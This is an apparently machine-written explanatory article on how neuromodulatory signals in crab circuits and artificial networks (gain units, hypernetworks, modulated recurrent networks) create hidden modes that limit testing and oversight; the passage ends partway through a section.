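# Do internal modulation mechanisms make neural network behaviour harder to predict and oversee?

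## What modulation means in brains and artificial networks

Neuromodulation is the process by which a nerve cell releases a chemical that changes how other nerve cells respond to their inputs or how they learn. The best-known of these chemicals are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can contain a similar arrangement, in which one part of the network computes a signal that alters how another part works. Engineers add such parts to make a network more flexible, but this flexibility also makes the network harder to test. Even if its connection strengths, or weights, stay as they were during the tests, its behaviour may change, because it also depends on an internal signal that the tester may neither see nor control. This raises the question of whether such signals make networks harder to predict, oversee and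 understand.

### Neuromodulators and ordinary neurotransmitters

Most fast signalling in the brain relies on glutamate, which excites the receiving cell, and GABA, which inhibits it. A cell releases them at a synapse, a contact point where the next cell's receptors are only tens of nanometres away. The signal takes about one millisecond (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*) and involves only the two cells in contact. Cells mostly release neuromodulators from swellings along their fibres that usually face no particular partner. The neuromodulators then diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell within reach that has the right receptor. Most of these receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly, so the effect begins later and lasts longer, from hundreds of milliseconds to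 several minutes.

According to the review *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, neuromodulators bias or tune how a circuit handles its other inputs, and do not typically carry precise, moment-to-moment information. The review cites an experiment by Tang and Trussell on a part of the brainstem that combines hearing with other senses. Serotonin strengthened the inputs from the other senses while weakening those from auditory fibres. Serotonin also affects learning. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, it can shift the threshold at which a synapse undergoes lasting strengthening.

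It is safer to identify a modulator by its effect, which is to change how its target responds to other signals, than by its speed or reach, which are only rough guides. Dopamine can act in bursts of about 100 milliseconds within spots less than five micrometres across, and one type of serotonin receptor responds within a few milliseconds. Acetylcholine is an ordinary synaptic transmitter where nerves meet muscle, but Özçete and colleagues conclude that in the brain it probably works mainly by diffusion. These chemicals also do not each have a single job. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes several modulators contributing to the same task, at scales from one synapse to the whole network.

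This idea took hold in the 1980s, when experiments on small circuits, such as the one that drives a crab's stomach, showed that fixed wiring could produce variable output. Theorists then added modulators to models that had treated circuits as hard-wired, as Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues recount in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024). A later formulation, in *Brainstem Modulation of Large-Scale Intrinsic Cortical Activity Correlations*, separates an "activity state", which varies over milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, from a "dynamic state", which varies over seconds to tens of seconds and multiplies the effect of the activity state's variables. The article calls this division likely oversimplified, but the division carries over well to artificial networks.

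### The general form

A network without modulation turns an input x into an output by a rule that its weights fix, so that output = f(x; weights). Modulation adds one more quantity:

output = f(x; weights, m), with m = g(context, history).

Here f is the main network, g is the modulator, and m is the modulatory signal, which is often a few numbers. Context means what the modulator currently receives, which can be the input x, the activity of the main network, or a separate cue such as a label for the current task. History means the effects of earlier events that remain in the modulator.

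*Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (2018) implements modulation directly. In an ordinary network, each unit has an activation function σ that converts its summed input x into its output. The 2018 design replaces σ(x) with σ(mᵀ(x·w_s + w_b)), where the vector w_s determines how strongly m scales the input and w_b determines how far m shifts it. A second network computes m from a context signal. If this network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its past state back into itself, m can improve as more information about the task arrives.

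The simplest way for m to act is to multiply a unit's response by a factor, called its gain. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), the gains are γ = 1 + α·tanh(Ac + b), where c is a context vector, A and b are learned, and α limits how far any gain can move from 1. The context changes how much each unit contributes without changing the weights.

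The signal can also set how quickly a unit changes, through a gate. A gate is a gain, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes for itself. In *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks*, Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025) multiply each model neuron's rate of change by such a gate. The neuron updates at full speed when the gate is 1, very slowly when it is near 0, and not at all when it is 0. The gate therefore controls the neuron's time constant, which is roughly the time the neuron takes to lose its old state.

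A modulator may act on learning instead. Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the change in a connection as

Δw ∝ f(pre, post) · m,

where f(pre, post) measures the recent joint activity of the two units that the connection links. When m is zero the connection stays as it is, whatever the units do; when m is large the same activity leaves a lasting trace. Here the effect can outlive the signal, since the altered weight remains after m has returned to zero.

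Finally, m can determine which parts of the network are used. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel subnetworks.

### One unit that computes two functions

A single unit shows why this matters for testing. Suppose its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if m(x1 + x2) exceeds 1.5.

| x1 | x2 | Output when m = 1 | Output when m = 2 |
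|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes AND when m = 1, firing only if both inputs are on, and OR when m = 2, firing if either is on. Dividing both sides of m(x1 + x2) > 1.5 by m gives x1 + x2 > 1.5/m, so raising the gain has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The fact that changing a unit's threshold can change the function it computes is as old as the theory of neural networks. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes this for the simplified neurons of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a two-input unit computes AND at a threshold of two and OR at a threshold of one.

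A tester who tries all four inputs at m = 1 would conclude that the unit computes AND, which is wrong for two of the four inputs at m = 2, where it computes OR. A mode is a way of behaving that lasts while m stays within a certain range, and OR is a hidden mode for this tester. The unit has three modes: it never fires when m is 0.75 or below, computes AND when m is above 0.75 and up to 1.5, and computes OR when m is above 1.5. Raising m from 0.8 to 1.4 therefore doesn't change the function, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 does. Tests at a few values of m could easily miss such a boundary, but anyone who has the formula can work out all three modes on paper.

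### Modulation by the present input and modulation by the past

Suppose first that m depends only on the current input. The output is then f(x; weights, g(x)), which is another fixed function of x. For example, if m is 2 when x1 is on and 1 otherwise, the unit fires only for (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it copies x1. A tester can establish this by trying all four inputs in any order, without knowing that m exists. A large network has too many possible inputs to try them all, so tests can still miss behaviour, but that problem exists without modulation too.

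Now let m start at 1 and switch permanently to 2 once both inputs have been on together. A tester who presents (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order records an AND table, but the last test switches the unit to OR. If the tester then presents (0, 1) again, the output is 1 instead of 0. A tester who resets the unit before every trial never sees the OR behaviour. The unit still follows a fixed rule, but its output now depends on its starting state and the whole sequence of inputs. There are four possible single inputs, but 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten.

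Which case a real system belongs to depends on what the tester counts as the input. A context cue that reaches only the modulator is still part of the input, and a tester who leaves it out can miss a mode even in a system with no memory. Trial length also matters, as a recent hardware experiment illustrates.

Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026), in *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, built a network of 60 artificial neurons from analogue circuits on a chip and used it to tell the spoken word "five" from "nine". The weights on the chip never changed. A separate modulator, running on an ordinary computer, received the sound, the neurons' activity and the current gains. Every 40 milliseconds it moved three gains up or down, two on the chip and one in the readout, the small trained layer that turns the neurons' activity into an answer. Each update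 followed

a_n = a_(n−1) + s·δ_n, with gain g_n = exp(a_n),

where δ_n is the modulator's latest output and s is a step size. Each gain is therefore a running total of all the adjustments so far, kept within a factor of 1.3 of its baseline. Two recordings may contain the same sound in their tenth window and meet different gains there. For a tester who examines 40-millisecond snippets, m carries history. For a tester who examines whole recordings, and starts each one from the same state, the recording itself determines m, apart from noise in the analogue circuits.

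Average accuracy over five such networks rose from 71.4% to 88.6%. To find out why, Mehta and colleagues changed only the gains, leaving the trained modulator and readout as they were. Clamping the gains, which means holding them constant at their average, lowered accuracy by 18.8 percentage points, and applying the gains from a different recording lowered it by 14.1 points. These figures are rough, with standard deviations of 13 and 11 points across the five networks, but they mean that a test with clamped gains would have greatly underestimated the working system's accuracy. The experiment is weaker evidence that the task needed modulation, because a readout retrained without any modulation reached 83.9%, and the 4.7-point gap was not statistically significant.

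Other designs give the modulator memory on purpose. Costacurta and colleagues use a small recurrent network as the modulator, and it changes much more slowly than the network it modulates. In most of their experiments, its time constant is ten times as long. Earlier inputs to the modulator therefore still affect how the main network processes the current input.

### Predicting, overseeing and interpreting

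*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. These outcomes may concern one query to one system or the future of the whole field. For modulated networks, the relevant question is how well tests before use indicate what a single system will do in use. People can predict a system in this sense without knowing every output in advance. For the unit above, it would be enough to know how often m will exceed 1.5.

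Oversight takes place while a system is in use. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises it as people's ability to monitor, interpret and override the system. These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. An overseer who sees only the inputs and outputs of a modulated network may not notice a change of mode until an output goes wrong. Access to m could give earlier warning if the overseer knows which values of m go with which behaviour.

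To interpret a network is to explain its outputs by what happens inside it. With modulation, the explanation has to cover what the main network computes at each value of m and what sets m. A network can be easy to interpret but still hard to predict. The AND/OR unit is about as easy to interpret as a network can be, yet nobody can predict its output for (0, 1) without knowing m. Li and colleagues list interpretability among the open tasks for larger designs modelled on neurotransmitters, including the question of whether the added signals influence learning as intended.

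### Which mechanisms count as modulation

Researchers disagree about how far the term extends, and the test case is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. An LSTM keeps a store of numbers c and updates it at each step by

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·c̃_t.

The forget gate f_t determines how much of the old content survives, and the input gate i_t determines how much of the new candidate content c̃_t enters. Costacurta and colleagues call the forget gate "a form of modulation". In a simplified, linear version of their own network, the update is w_t = s_t·w_(t−1) + input, where the modulatory signal s_t multiplies the old state, as the forget gate does. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the dynamics of their modulated network. Goto and colleagues draw the same parallel for gates that set time constants. Mehta and colleagues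 extend it to self-attention, which language models use to weigh the other words in a text.

Li and colleagues take the narrower view, arguing that an LSTM learns its gating thresholds only through training and has no explicit modulatory stimulus comparable to a neurotransmitter. They also argue that no single learned gating function can capture gating in the brain, which runs on several timescales at once. They add that the LSTM's memory store has a different purpose, which is to keep the training signal from vanishing or exploding over long sequences.

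The first of these objections is only partly right. Training does fix the weights from which an LSTM computes its gates, but the gates take new values at every step, depending on the input and the network's own state. The modulator that Li and colleagues propose may also acquire its weights through training. The designs still differ in where the signal is found. In a design with two networks, m is a short list of numbers that an engineer can record or clamp, whereas the gates in an LSTM depend on the same internal state that carries the rest of the computation, and each element of the store has its own gates. A study of hidden modes has to include LSTM gates, since they too let the past change the response to the present input. The narrower definition is still useful for oversight because it picks out the systems in which the signal is easiest to find.

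## Circuits that look alike until a modulator or stress is applied

The crab's stomach circuit is an early example of fixed wiring with variable output. Under ordinary conditions, the circuits of different crabs produce much the same rhythm, but they can behave very differently when exposed to a modulator, heat or acid. Testing a circuit under ordinary conditions therefore does little to predict how it will respond to these changes.

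### The pyloric circuit and its modulators

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 26 to 30 nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, count more than 30 substances that modulate it. They study the pyloric circuit, which has 13 cells in the Jonah crab and repeats a three-phase cycle about once a second. A pacemaker of three cells, one anterior burster and two pyloric dilators (PD), fires first and inhibits the rest. When the pacemaker stops firing, the single lateral pyloric cell (LP) recovers and fires, the pyloric constrictor cells (PY) follow, and the pacemaker fires again. Researchers can identify the same cells in every crab, and the ganglion keeps working for days in a dish, so they can compare one circuit across hundreds of animals.

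Different modulators produce different versions of this rhythm. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (Schneider, Cronin and colleagues, 2024) describes three peptides, proctolin, CCAP and RPCH, that activate the same electric current in different cells. Proctolin acts on nearly the whole circuit, whereas CCAP and RPCH activate the current only in the anterior burster and LP. CCAP makes LP fire faster, while proctolin produces a rhythm close to the natural one. Here, m from the previous section is a list of modulator concentrations, and a cell's receptors determine how strongly each one affects it.

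### Removing the modulators

Most modulators reach the ganglion along a single nerve. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cut or blocked this nerve in 115 dissected ganglia and measured the rhythm half an hour later. Every rhythm had slowed, and 9 had stopped. The average frequency fell from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second. The standard deviation barely changed (0.29 before, 0.30 after), so it rose from about 24% of the average to 58%. A ganglion's initial frequency only weakly predicted its later frequency, with a correlation of 0.41, and accounted for only about 17% of the variation in it.

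The timing of the cells within each cycle also changed. With the nerve intact, LP started firing at about the same point in the cycle whether the rhythm was fast or slow. After the cut, this point depended strongly on the frequency (correlation 0.83). Someone who had studied only intact ganglia could have mistaken the constant timing for a fixed property of the wiring.

Earlier papers misled many researchers into believing that cutting the nerve usually silences the rhythm. The published examples tended to show silent ganglia, because the effects of modulators are easiest to see in them. The long-term effect of the cut is still disputed. Hamood and colleagues recorded 19 ganglia for about six days after the cut and found that they stayed slow, but *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal* (More-Potdar and Golowasch, 2023) reports that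 the circuit regains a stable rhythm without its modulators.

### A map of irregular rhythms

Frequency and timing describe a regular rhythm well, but they are meaningless when the rhythm breaks up. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues therefore built a map that includes irregular activity. They divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds and summarised when the PD and LP cells fired in each. An algorithm then placed similar segments close together on a plane. The researchers inspected the clusters and named 12 states, from a regular rhythm to silence. They drew the boundaries by hand, and this kind of algorithm can produce clusters even from random data. However, a second algorithm gave a roughly similar layout.

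In 141 crabs, removing the modulators lowered the probability of the regular state by 31 percentage points. The circuits changed in different ways. In some, the LP neuron fired weakly or skipped cycles, in others the bursts became irregular, and a few circuits fell silent. The researchers also analysed ganglia that received one of four modulators after the removal, including oxotremorine, a drug that imitates acetylcholine.

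| Modulator added after the cut | Regular rhythm | LP weak or skipping | Irregular bursts | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| RPCH | 73% | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| Proctolin | 69% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| Oxotremorine | 78% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Serotonin | 27% | 19% | 17% | 1% |

Serotonin made the regular rhythm rarer, and the other three modulators made it more common. The regular rhythms also differed, since those under proctolin lay in a different part of the map from those under any other modulator in the comparison.

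An overseer would want warning of such changes, and often there was some. When acid, extra potassium, serotonin or the loss of modulators caused the change, the length of the cycle became increasingly variable before the circuit left the regular state. This did not happen with heat or strongly alkaline fluid. Even so, in about 2,000 changes of state under heat, altered acidity or extra potassium, no circuit went straight from a regular rhythm to silence.

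### Similar rhythms from different components

In the conference abstract *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (2018), Eve Marder, whose group at Brandeis University has done much of this work, explains why similar circuits fail differently. Many of the quantities that shape the rhythm vary two- to sixfold. Several combinations of these quantities produce a good enough rhythm, so each crab can have a different combination. All of the crabs cope well with large disturbances, but extreme ones make their circuits "crash" in ways that depend on the combination.

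Heat can reveal differences between circuits that look alike. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the pacemaker from the other cells and heated 14 of these pacemakers to as much as 31°C. The variation in frequency between crabs did not grow significantly between 11 and 19°C, but it grew strongly at higher temperatures. Three pacemakers kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Of those that stopped, some did so gradually as their oscillations shrank, and others stopped abruptly from full strength. In a simple mathematical model of the pacemaker, versions that behaved almost identically at 11°C also diverged when hot. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019), in *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, heated living crabs and found that the heart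 and pyloric rhythms both became irregular, with the heart failing at different temperatures in different animals.

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested 15 ganglia in fluids ranging from acidic (pH 5.5) to strongly alkaline (pH 10.4). The rhythm generally held between pH 6.1 and 8.8. Outside that range, the ganglia differed. At pH 10.4, for example, one had a slow, weak rhythm while another still had a strong one. The ganglion can also produce a second, slower rhythm that drives the teeth inside the stomach, but this rhythm is often absent after dissection. At pH 8.8 or above, a similar rhythm appeared in 10 of the 15 ganglia.

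Stresses can also combine in ways that testing each one alone would miss. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated ganglia from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or alkaline fluid. Below 23°C the three groups looked much alike, apart from fewer spikes from the LP neuron in alkaline fluid. At 23°C all 15 ganglia in normal fluid still had a normal, strong rhythm at least 95% of the time, but 2 of 8 in acidic fluid and 2 of 6 in alkaline fluid did not.

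### Tracing the hidden differences

No one can measure every ion channel and synapse in a living circuit, so Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) used simulated circuits in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*. They generated 750 model neurons, drawing the conductances of seven types of ion channel at random from plausible ranges. A conductance measures how easily current flows through the channels of one type. The researchers then joined the neurons in pairs that inhibit each other and kept the pairs that fired alternately, with each cell starting half a cycle after the other, to within 3% of the cycle. About half of the 281,625 possible pairs could do this with suitable synapses, and the researchers picked 7,690 circuits from these for close study.

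They raised and lowered each conductance in 15 steps and calculated a stability value θ, which is the average closeness of the circuit's timing to its original timing over all the steps. Circuits with nearly the same timing at the start had very different values of θ. Particular combinations of conductances nevertheless predicted how a circuit would respond to a given change, even without knowledge of the rest. Onasch and Gjorgjieva could also estimate the effect of changing two conductances together from the effects of changing each alone, using

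θ₁₂ = (αθ₁ + βθ₂)^γ,

where they fitted α, β and γ to the simulations. These are encouraging results for interpretation, but they come from circuits of two cells in which every number is known. The circuits also resembled one another mainly in timing, since their cycles could last anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Another modelling paper, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used a stricter standard of similarity. All the simulated pyloric circuits in one of its sets had the same order of bursts and similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the permitted range.

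Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, built two-cell circuits from live crab neurons. A computer read each cell's voltage and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse would have produced, so the researchers could set the synapse's threshold, the voltage at which it began to act. In "release" circuits, which have a high threshold, the active cell eventually drops below the threshold and stops inhibiting its partner. In "escape" circuits, which have a low threshold, the inhibited cell climbs above it and shuts the other down. At some settings the two kinds did not differ significantly in frequency or in spikes per burst. When the researchers warmed them by 10°C, 9 of 15 release circuits stopped, while escape circuits with well-matched cells kept an almost constant rhythm.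 A modulatory current restored the release circuits but had little effect on the escape circuits.

Two details weaken this result. The circuits already differed beforehand, because each cell was active for about 42% of the cycle in release circuits and 20% in escape circuits, so measuring this would have given a clue. The release circuits were also fragile only when the artificial currents did not vary with temperature. When Morozova and colleagues made these currents increase with temperature, as natural ones do, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating.

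In the clearest case with a known cause, an injury revealed a hidden difference between animals. The sea slug *Tritonia* escapes from danger by flexing its whole body repeatedly. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, cut a nerve connection between the two sides of the brain in 11 slugs and gave 11 others a sham operation. Before surgery, the two groups swam equally well. Afterwards, one injured slug could no longer swim, while another managed five flexions against six in its uninjured partner. The standard deviation divided by the average rose from 0.21 to 0.64 in the injured group. Part of this rise reflects the lower average, but the variance also differed significantly between the groups.

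Sakurai and colleagues found that, in isolated brains, the impairment after injury depended on how strongly one cell in the swimming circuit inhibited another. The strength of this synapse accounted for 44% of the variation in impairment across 26 brains. When they artificially strengthened or weakened the synapse, the impairment changed accordingly, but the rhythm of the uninjured circuit stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the synapse was a cause of the impairment, and that observing normal swimming would not have revealed it.

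### Modulators that make animals more alike

The removal experiments also suggest that modulation limits the differences between crabs, because crabs resemble one another most while their natural modulators are present. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* (Schneider, Itani and colleagues, 2022) found direct evidence of this in a single cell, the LP neuron. High concentrations of peptides made its responses more alike across crabs.

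The 2024 experiments tested the idea on the whole circuit. The researchers cut the modulatory nerve in 15 crab ganglia and applied proctolin alone, then proctolin with CCAP, then all three peptides, keeping the total concentration the same. The cut roughly doubled how much frequency varied between crabs. At a total of 30 nanomolar, each additional peptide brought the variation closer to its natural level, and the timing of the bursts also became more alike. A repeat with 25 crabs gave the same result for most measures. Schneider and colleagues propose that mixing the peptides evens out their effects because they act on overlapping sets of cells.

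This effect was absent at 1 nanomolar, where the peptides barely act, and at 1 micromolar, where they already act at full strength. Adding more peptides did not make isolated LP cells more alike than proctolin alone did, so the effect probably arises from interactions between cells. The mixtures also did not consistently make each crab's rhythm steadier from one cycle to the next. Because the single peptide was always proctolin, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the number of peptides from the effect of which peptides were used.

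Modulation can also protect a circuit from stress. Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, found that modest warming stopped the slower stomach rhythm in isolated circuits, and that activating modulatory pathways restored it. But this protection can also hide differences between circuits from a tester. When Schneider and colleagues washed out the peptide mixture, the variation between crabs rose again, because the mixture had reduced the effect of the underlying differences without removing them.

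*Neuromodulation and Individuality* (Maloney, 2021) reviews evidence that modulators can mask or accentuate differences between animals. In fruit flies, lowering serotonin makes individuals vary more in their preference for light but less in their preference for odours. Maloney finds it harder to identify compelling cases where a modulator accentuates differences in the underlying circuit. This may be because evolution favours robust circuits, or because researchers have mostly looked for robustness.

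The AND/OR unit from the previous section shows how one modulator can both reveal and hide a difference between circuits. Two units each output 1 if m·w(x1 + x2) exceeds 1.5, with w = 0.9 in the first and w = 1.1 in the second. At m = 1 both compute AND. At m = 1.5 a single input contributes 1.35 in the first unit and 1.65 in the second, so the first still computes AND but the second computes OR. At m = 2 both compute OR. Someone who compared the units only at m = 1 and m = 2 would conclude they were interchangeable.

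### From crabs to AI models

Most of these experiments compare different animals, whereas a deployed AI model is one set of weights copied many times. Given the same inputs, internal state and random choices, the copies should behave alike, so the differences between crabs are no reason to expect copies of a model to diverge. The results that carry over to a single model are those in which one ganglion changes its rhythm as its modulators change, because the main network stays the same while m varies.

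Heat, acid and injury are weaker parallels. Heat and acid alter many ion channels at once, and the operation on the slugs removed a connection. The nearest equivalents in an AI model are changes to the weights, such as those made when a developer compresses the model or trains it further. The crashes show that similar behaviour can depend on different components, but they are only indirect evidence about what a modulator would do.

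Copying a model helps the tester, because a mode found in one copy is present in all of them. The tester can also reset a copy to the same starting state as often as necessary, whereas Hampton and colleagues could heat each ganglion only once. But copying removes the protection that variety gives a population. Half of the pacemakers that Rinberg and colleagues heated kept going at temperatures that stopped the others. If a value of m makes one copy of a model fail, it will make every copy in the same state fail.

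The differences between crabs are more like the differences between separately trained versions of a model that earn the same score. Different sets of weights can earn the same score, just as different combinations of ion channels can produce an adequate rhythm. So two versions could behave alike on the usual tests and still differ at a value of m that those tests don't cover. The animal experiments make this plausible, but only experiments on AI models can show how often it happens. Until then, a developer who has tested one version over a wide range of m has little reason to assume that the results hold for a retrained version just because it has the same score.

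## Networks that scale another network's activity or weights

The most direct artificial counterpart of the crab's modulators is a second network that adjusts the main one while it runs. In some designs the second network writes every weight of the main network, and in others it sends only two or three numbers. A short signal is easier to record, plot and hold fixed, so the signal's length affects how well people can oversee the system.

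### Hypernetworks and the 2018 network

*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea to the "fast weight programmers" that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1992, in which a slow network learned to change the weights of a fast one to suit the context. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, applied it to larger modern networks and introduced the current name. A hypernetwork g receives a context and outputs the weights of the main network f:

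output = f(x; weights), with weights = g(context).

In a hypernetwork, the modulatory signal m is the complete set of weights for f. During training, the error passes back through f to g, so g learns to produce weights that reduce it. Ha and colleagues used hypernetworks to give an LSTM new weights at each time step, and came close to the best results of the time in language modelling, handwriting generation and translation.

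A single hypernetwork can produce many different main networks depending on the context, so a test in one context examines only one of them. The context is often a description of the task, but *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) also covers designs that use random noise. In those designs, the main network can process the same input with different weights on different runs.

Writing every weight also makes m very long. If a main network has 100 units that all connect to one another, m needs 10,000 numbers. Costacurta and colleagues point out that, in practice, Ha's group used a simpler recurrent design in which the hypernetwork only scaled the rows of a learned weight matrix. This takes one number per row, or 100 in this example.

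The 2018 network from section one goes further by having all its units share one short m, which sets the slope and offset of their activation functions. The researchers tested it on agents that learn from rewards and had to work out a new task in each episode. The modulator received the past observations, actions and rewards, while the main network received only the current observation and had no memory of its own. Whatever the agent learned during an episode could therefore affect its behaviour only through m.

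In the simplest task, the agent had to point at a target whose displayed position was wrong by an unknown amount. At the start of an episode, m hardly depended on this error, but it then settled at a value that varied smoothly with the error. As the error changed, some units' slopes went from positive to negative, so those units responded less to larger inputs instead of more. Other units had slopes near zero and effectively stopped contributing. The agents earned an average of 4,534 points per episode, compared with 4,679 for the best possible strategy.

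*Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* also describes a task in which reaching one target earned the agent 100 points and reaching the other lost it 50. With m clamped at its initial value, the agent explored. Once the researchers released m, the agent found the good target. When they clamped m again, it kept going there, though it became slightly worse at avoiding the bad one. They then swapped the targets, and the agent went to the wrong one every time until they released m and it adapted. Clamping can therefore stop an agent from drifting into an untested mode, but it also stops the agent from correcting itself when its surroundings change.

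### The neuromodulated recurrent network

Costacurta and colleagues apply a short signal to the weights themselves. Their design joins two recurrent networks through a pair of equations:

τ_z dz/dt = −z + W_z φ(z) + B_z u

τ_x dx/dt = −x + W_x(z) φ(x) + B_x u

The vector z holds the activity of the modulator's units, x holds the activity of the main network's units, and u is the input to both. The function φ is tanh, which squashes each value to between −1 and 1. The terms −z and −x make activity die away unless something sustains it, and τ_z and τ_x set how slowly this happens. The matrices B_z and B_x feed in the input, and W_z and W_x carry activity from one unit to another within each network. After training W_z is constant, but W_x changes with z:

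W_x(z) = s_1 ℓ_1 r_1ᵀ + s_2 ℓ_2 r_2ᵀ + … + s_K ℓ_K r_Kᵀ.

Here m is the list s_1 to s_K, which the modulator computes from z and keeps between 0 and 1. Each ℓ_k is a column of numbers and each r_kᵀ a row, with one number per unit, and their product is a rank-one matrix. This matrix measures how well the current activity matches the pattern r_k, then pushes the activity along the pattern ℓ_k by that amount. The factor s_k scales the strength of this loop. With 100 units and three loops, a change in m can alter all 10,000 weights at once, but only by combinations of three fixed matrices. Anyone who knows the 600 numbers in the patterns can reconstruct the whole matrix from the three values of m.

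Section one likened this signal to an LSTM's forget gate, and a simplified version of the network explains why. Suppose that the main network has no input and no tanh, that each ℓ_k equals r_k, and that the patterns have length one and are at right angles to one another. Let w_k be the amount of pattern k in the current activity. The second equation then splits into separate ones:

τ_x dw_k/dt = −w_k + s_k w_k = −(1 − s_k) w_k.

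If s_k stays constant, w_k decays with a time constant of τ_x/(1 − s_k). With τ_x = 10, the value used in most of the experiments, the time constant is 10 when s_k is 0 and 100 when s_k is 0.9. When s_k is 1, the pattern does not fade. The modulator therefore controls how long the main network keeps each piece of information, as a forget gate does. In the full network, the patterns can overlap and tanh mixes them, so one s_k can affect several pieces of information.

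### Clamping the signals in a timing task

To see what the modulator contributes, Costacurta and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a time interval. Two cues marked the beginning and end of the interval, and after a third cue the output had to rise in a straight line for the same length of time. Each modulated network had a main network with 100 units and three loops, and a modulator with 5 units. The ordinary networks used for comparison had three constant loops and 106 units, which gave them about as many parameters. The researchers trained ten networks of each kind on four intervals, then tested them on shorter and longer ones. The modulated networks made smaller errors on both the familiar and the new intervals, and the ordinary networks had particular trouble with the shorter intervals.

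The three signals were easy to relate to the task. Each changed at particular stages of a trial, and s_1 and s_3 also varied with the length of the interval. After the third cue, s_3 rose to 1 at a speed that depended on the interval. When the researchers clamped each signal in turn near its initial value, performance fell every time, most of all for s_1 and s_3. With s_3 clamped, the network could no longer adjust the slope of its output. This is stronger evidence than the plots alone, because a signal can vary with the interval without affecting the output.

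In a still simpler network, with one loop and no tanh, they could work out the signal in advance. If the output is to follow a curve f(t), then approximately

s(t) = [1 + τ_x f′(t)/(f(t) − d)] / (ℓᵀr),

where f′(t) is the slope of the curve and d is a constant that the readout adds. The signals in trained networks closely matched this prediction while the output was rising, even for intervals outside the training set. Few neural networks allow so complete an explanation, and it depends on knowing exactly what the output should be.

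### A new task from an unchanged main network

The next experiment by Costacurta and colleagues has a more worrying implication for oversight. It used four tasks in which a network sees a direction and must later report either that direction ("Pro") or the opposite one ("Anti"). The direction stays visible in the "Delay" tasks and disappears before the response in the "Memory" tasks. Only the modulator, now with 20 units, received the label identifying the task. The researchers trained the whole system on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, then froze the main network and retrained only the modulator on MemoryAnti.

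The modulated networks learned the new task more consistently than ordinary networks with retrained input weights, even though there were more of those input weights than parameters in the modulator. The main network's weights did not change, so checking them would not have revealed that the system had learned a new behaviour. A developer who approves such a system therefore has to approve the modulator too, and test the system again whenever the modulator changes.

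The new task combined two abilities the system already had, remembering a direction and reversing one. The experiment is evidence that a modulator can recombine existing abilities, but it doesn't show whether retraining could produce something unrelated to them.

### Behaviour between the trained settings

The crab experiments raised the possibility that two networks could score the same on the usual tests but behave differently at values of m between those tested. Tsuda, Pate and colleagues found this in artificial networks in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*. Their m is a single number that multiplies all the weights of a recurrent network, or those of a chosen group of units. In one experiment, they separately trained 29 networks to respond to a stimulus with an output of 1 when m was 1 and 0 when m was 9. All 29 learned this,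 but they differed at the values in between. The value of m at which the output was halfway between 1 and 0 ranged from 2.1 to 6.5, and some networks switched far more abruptly than others. At m = 4, some networks were therefore already closer to the second behaviour while others were still closer to the first.

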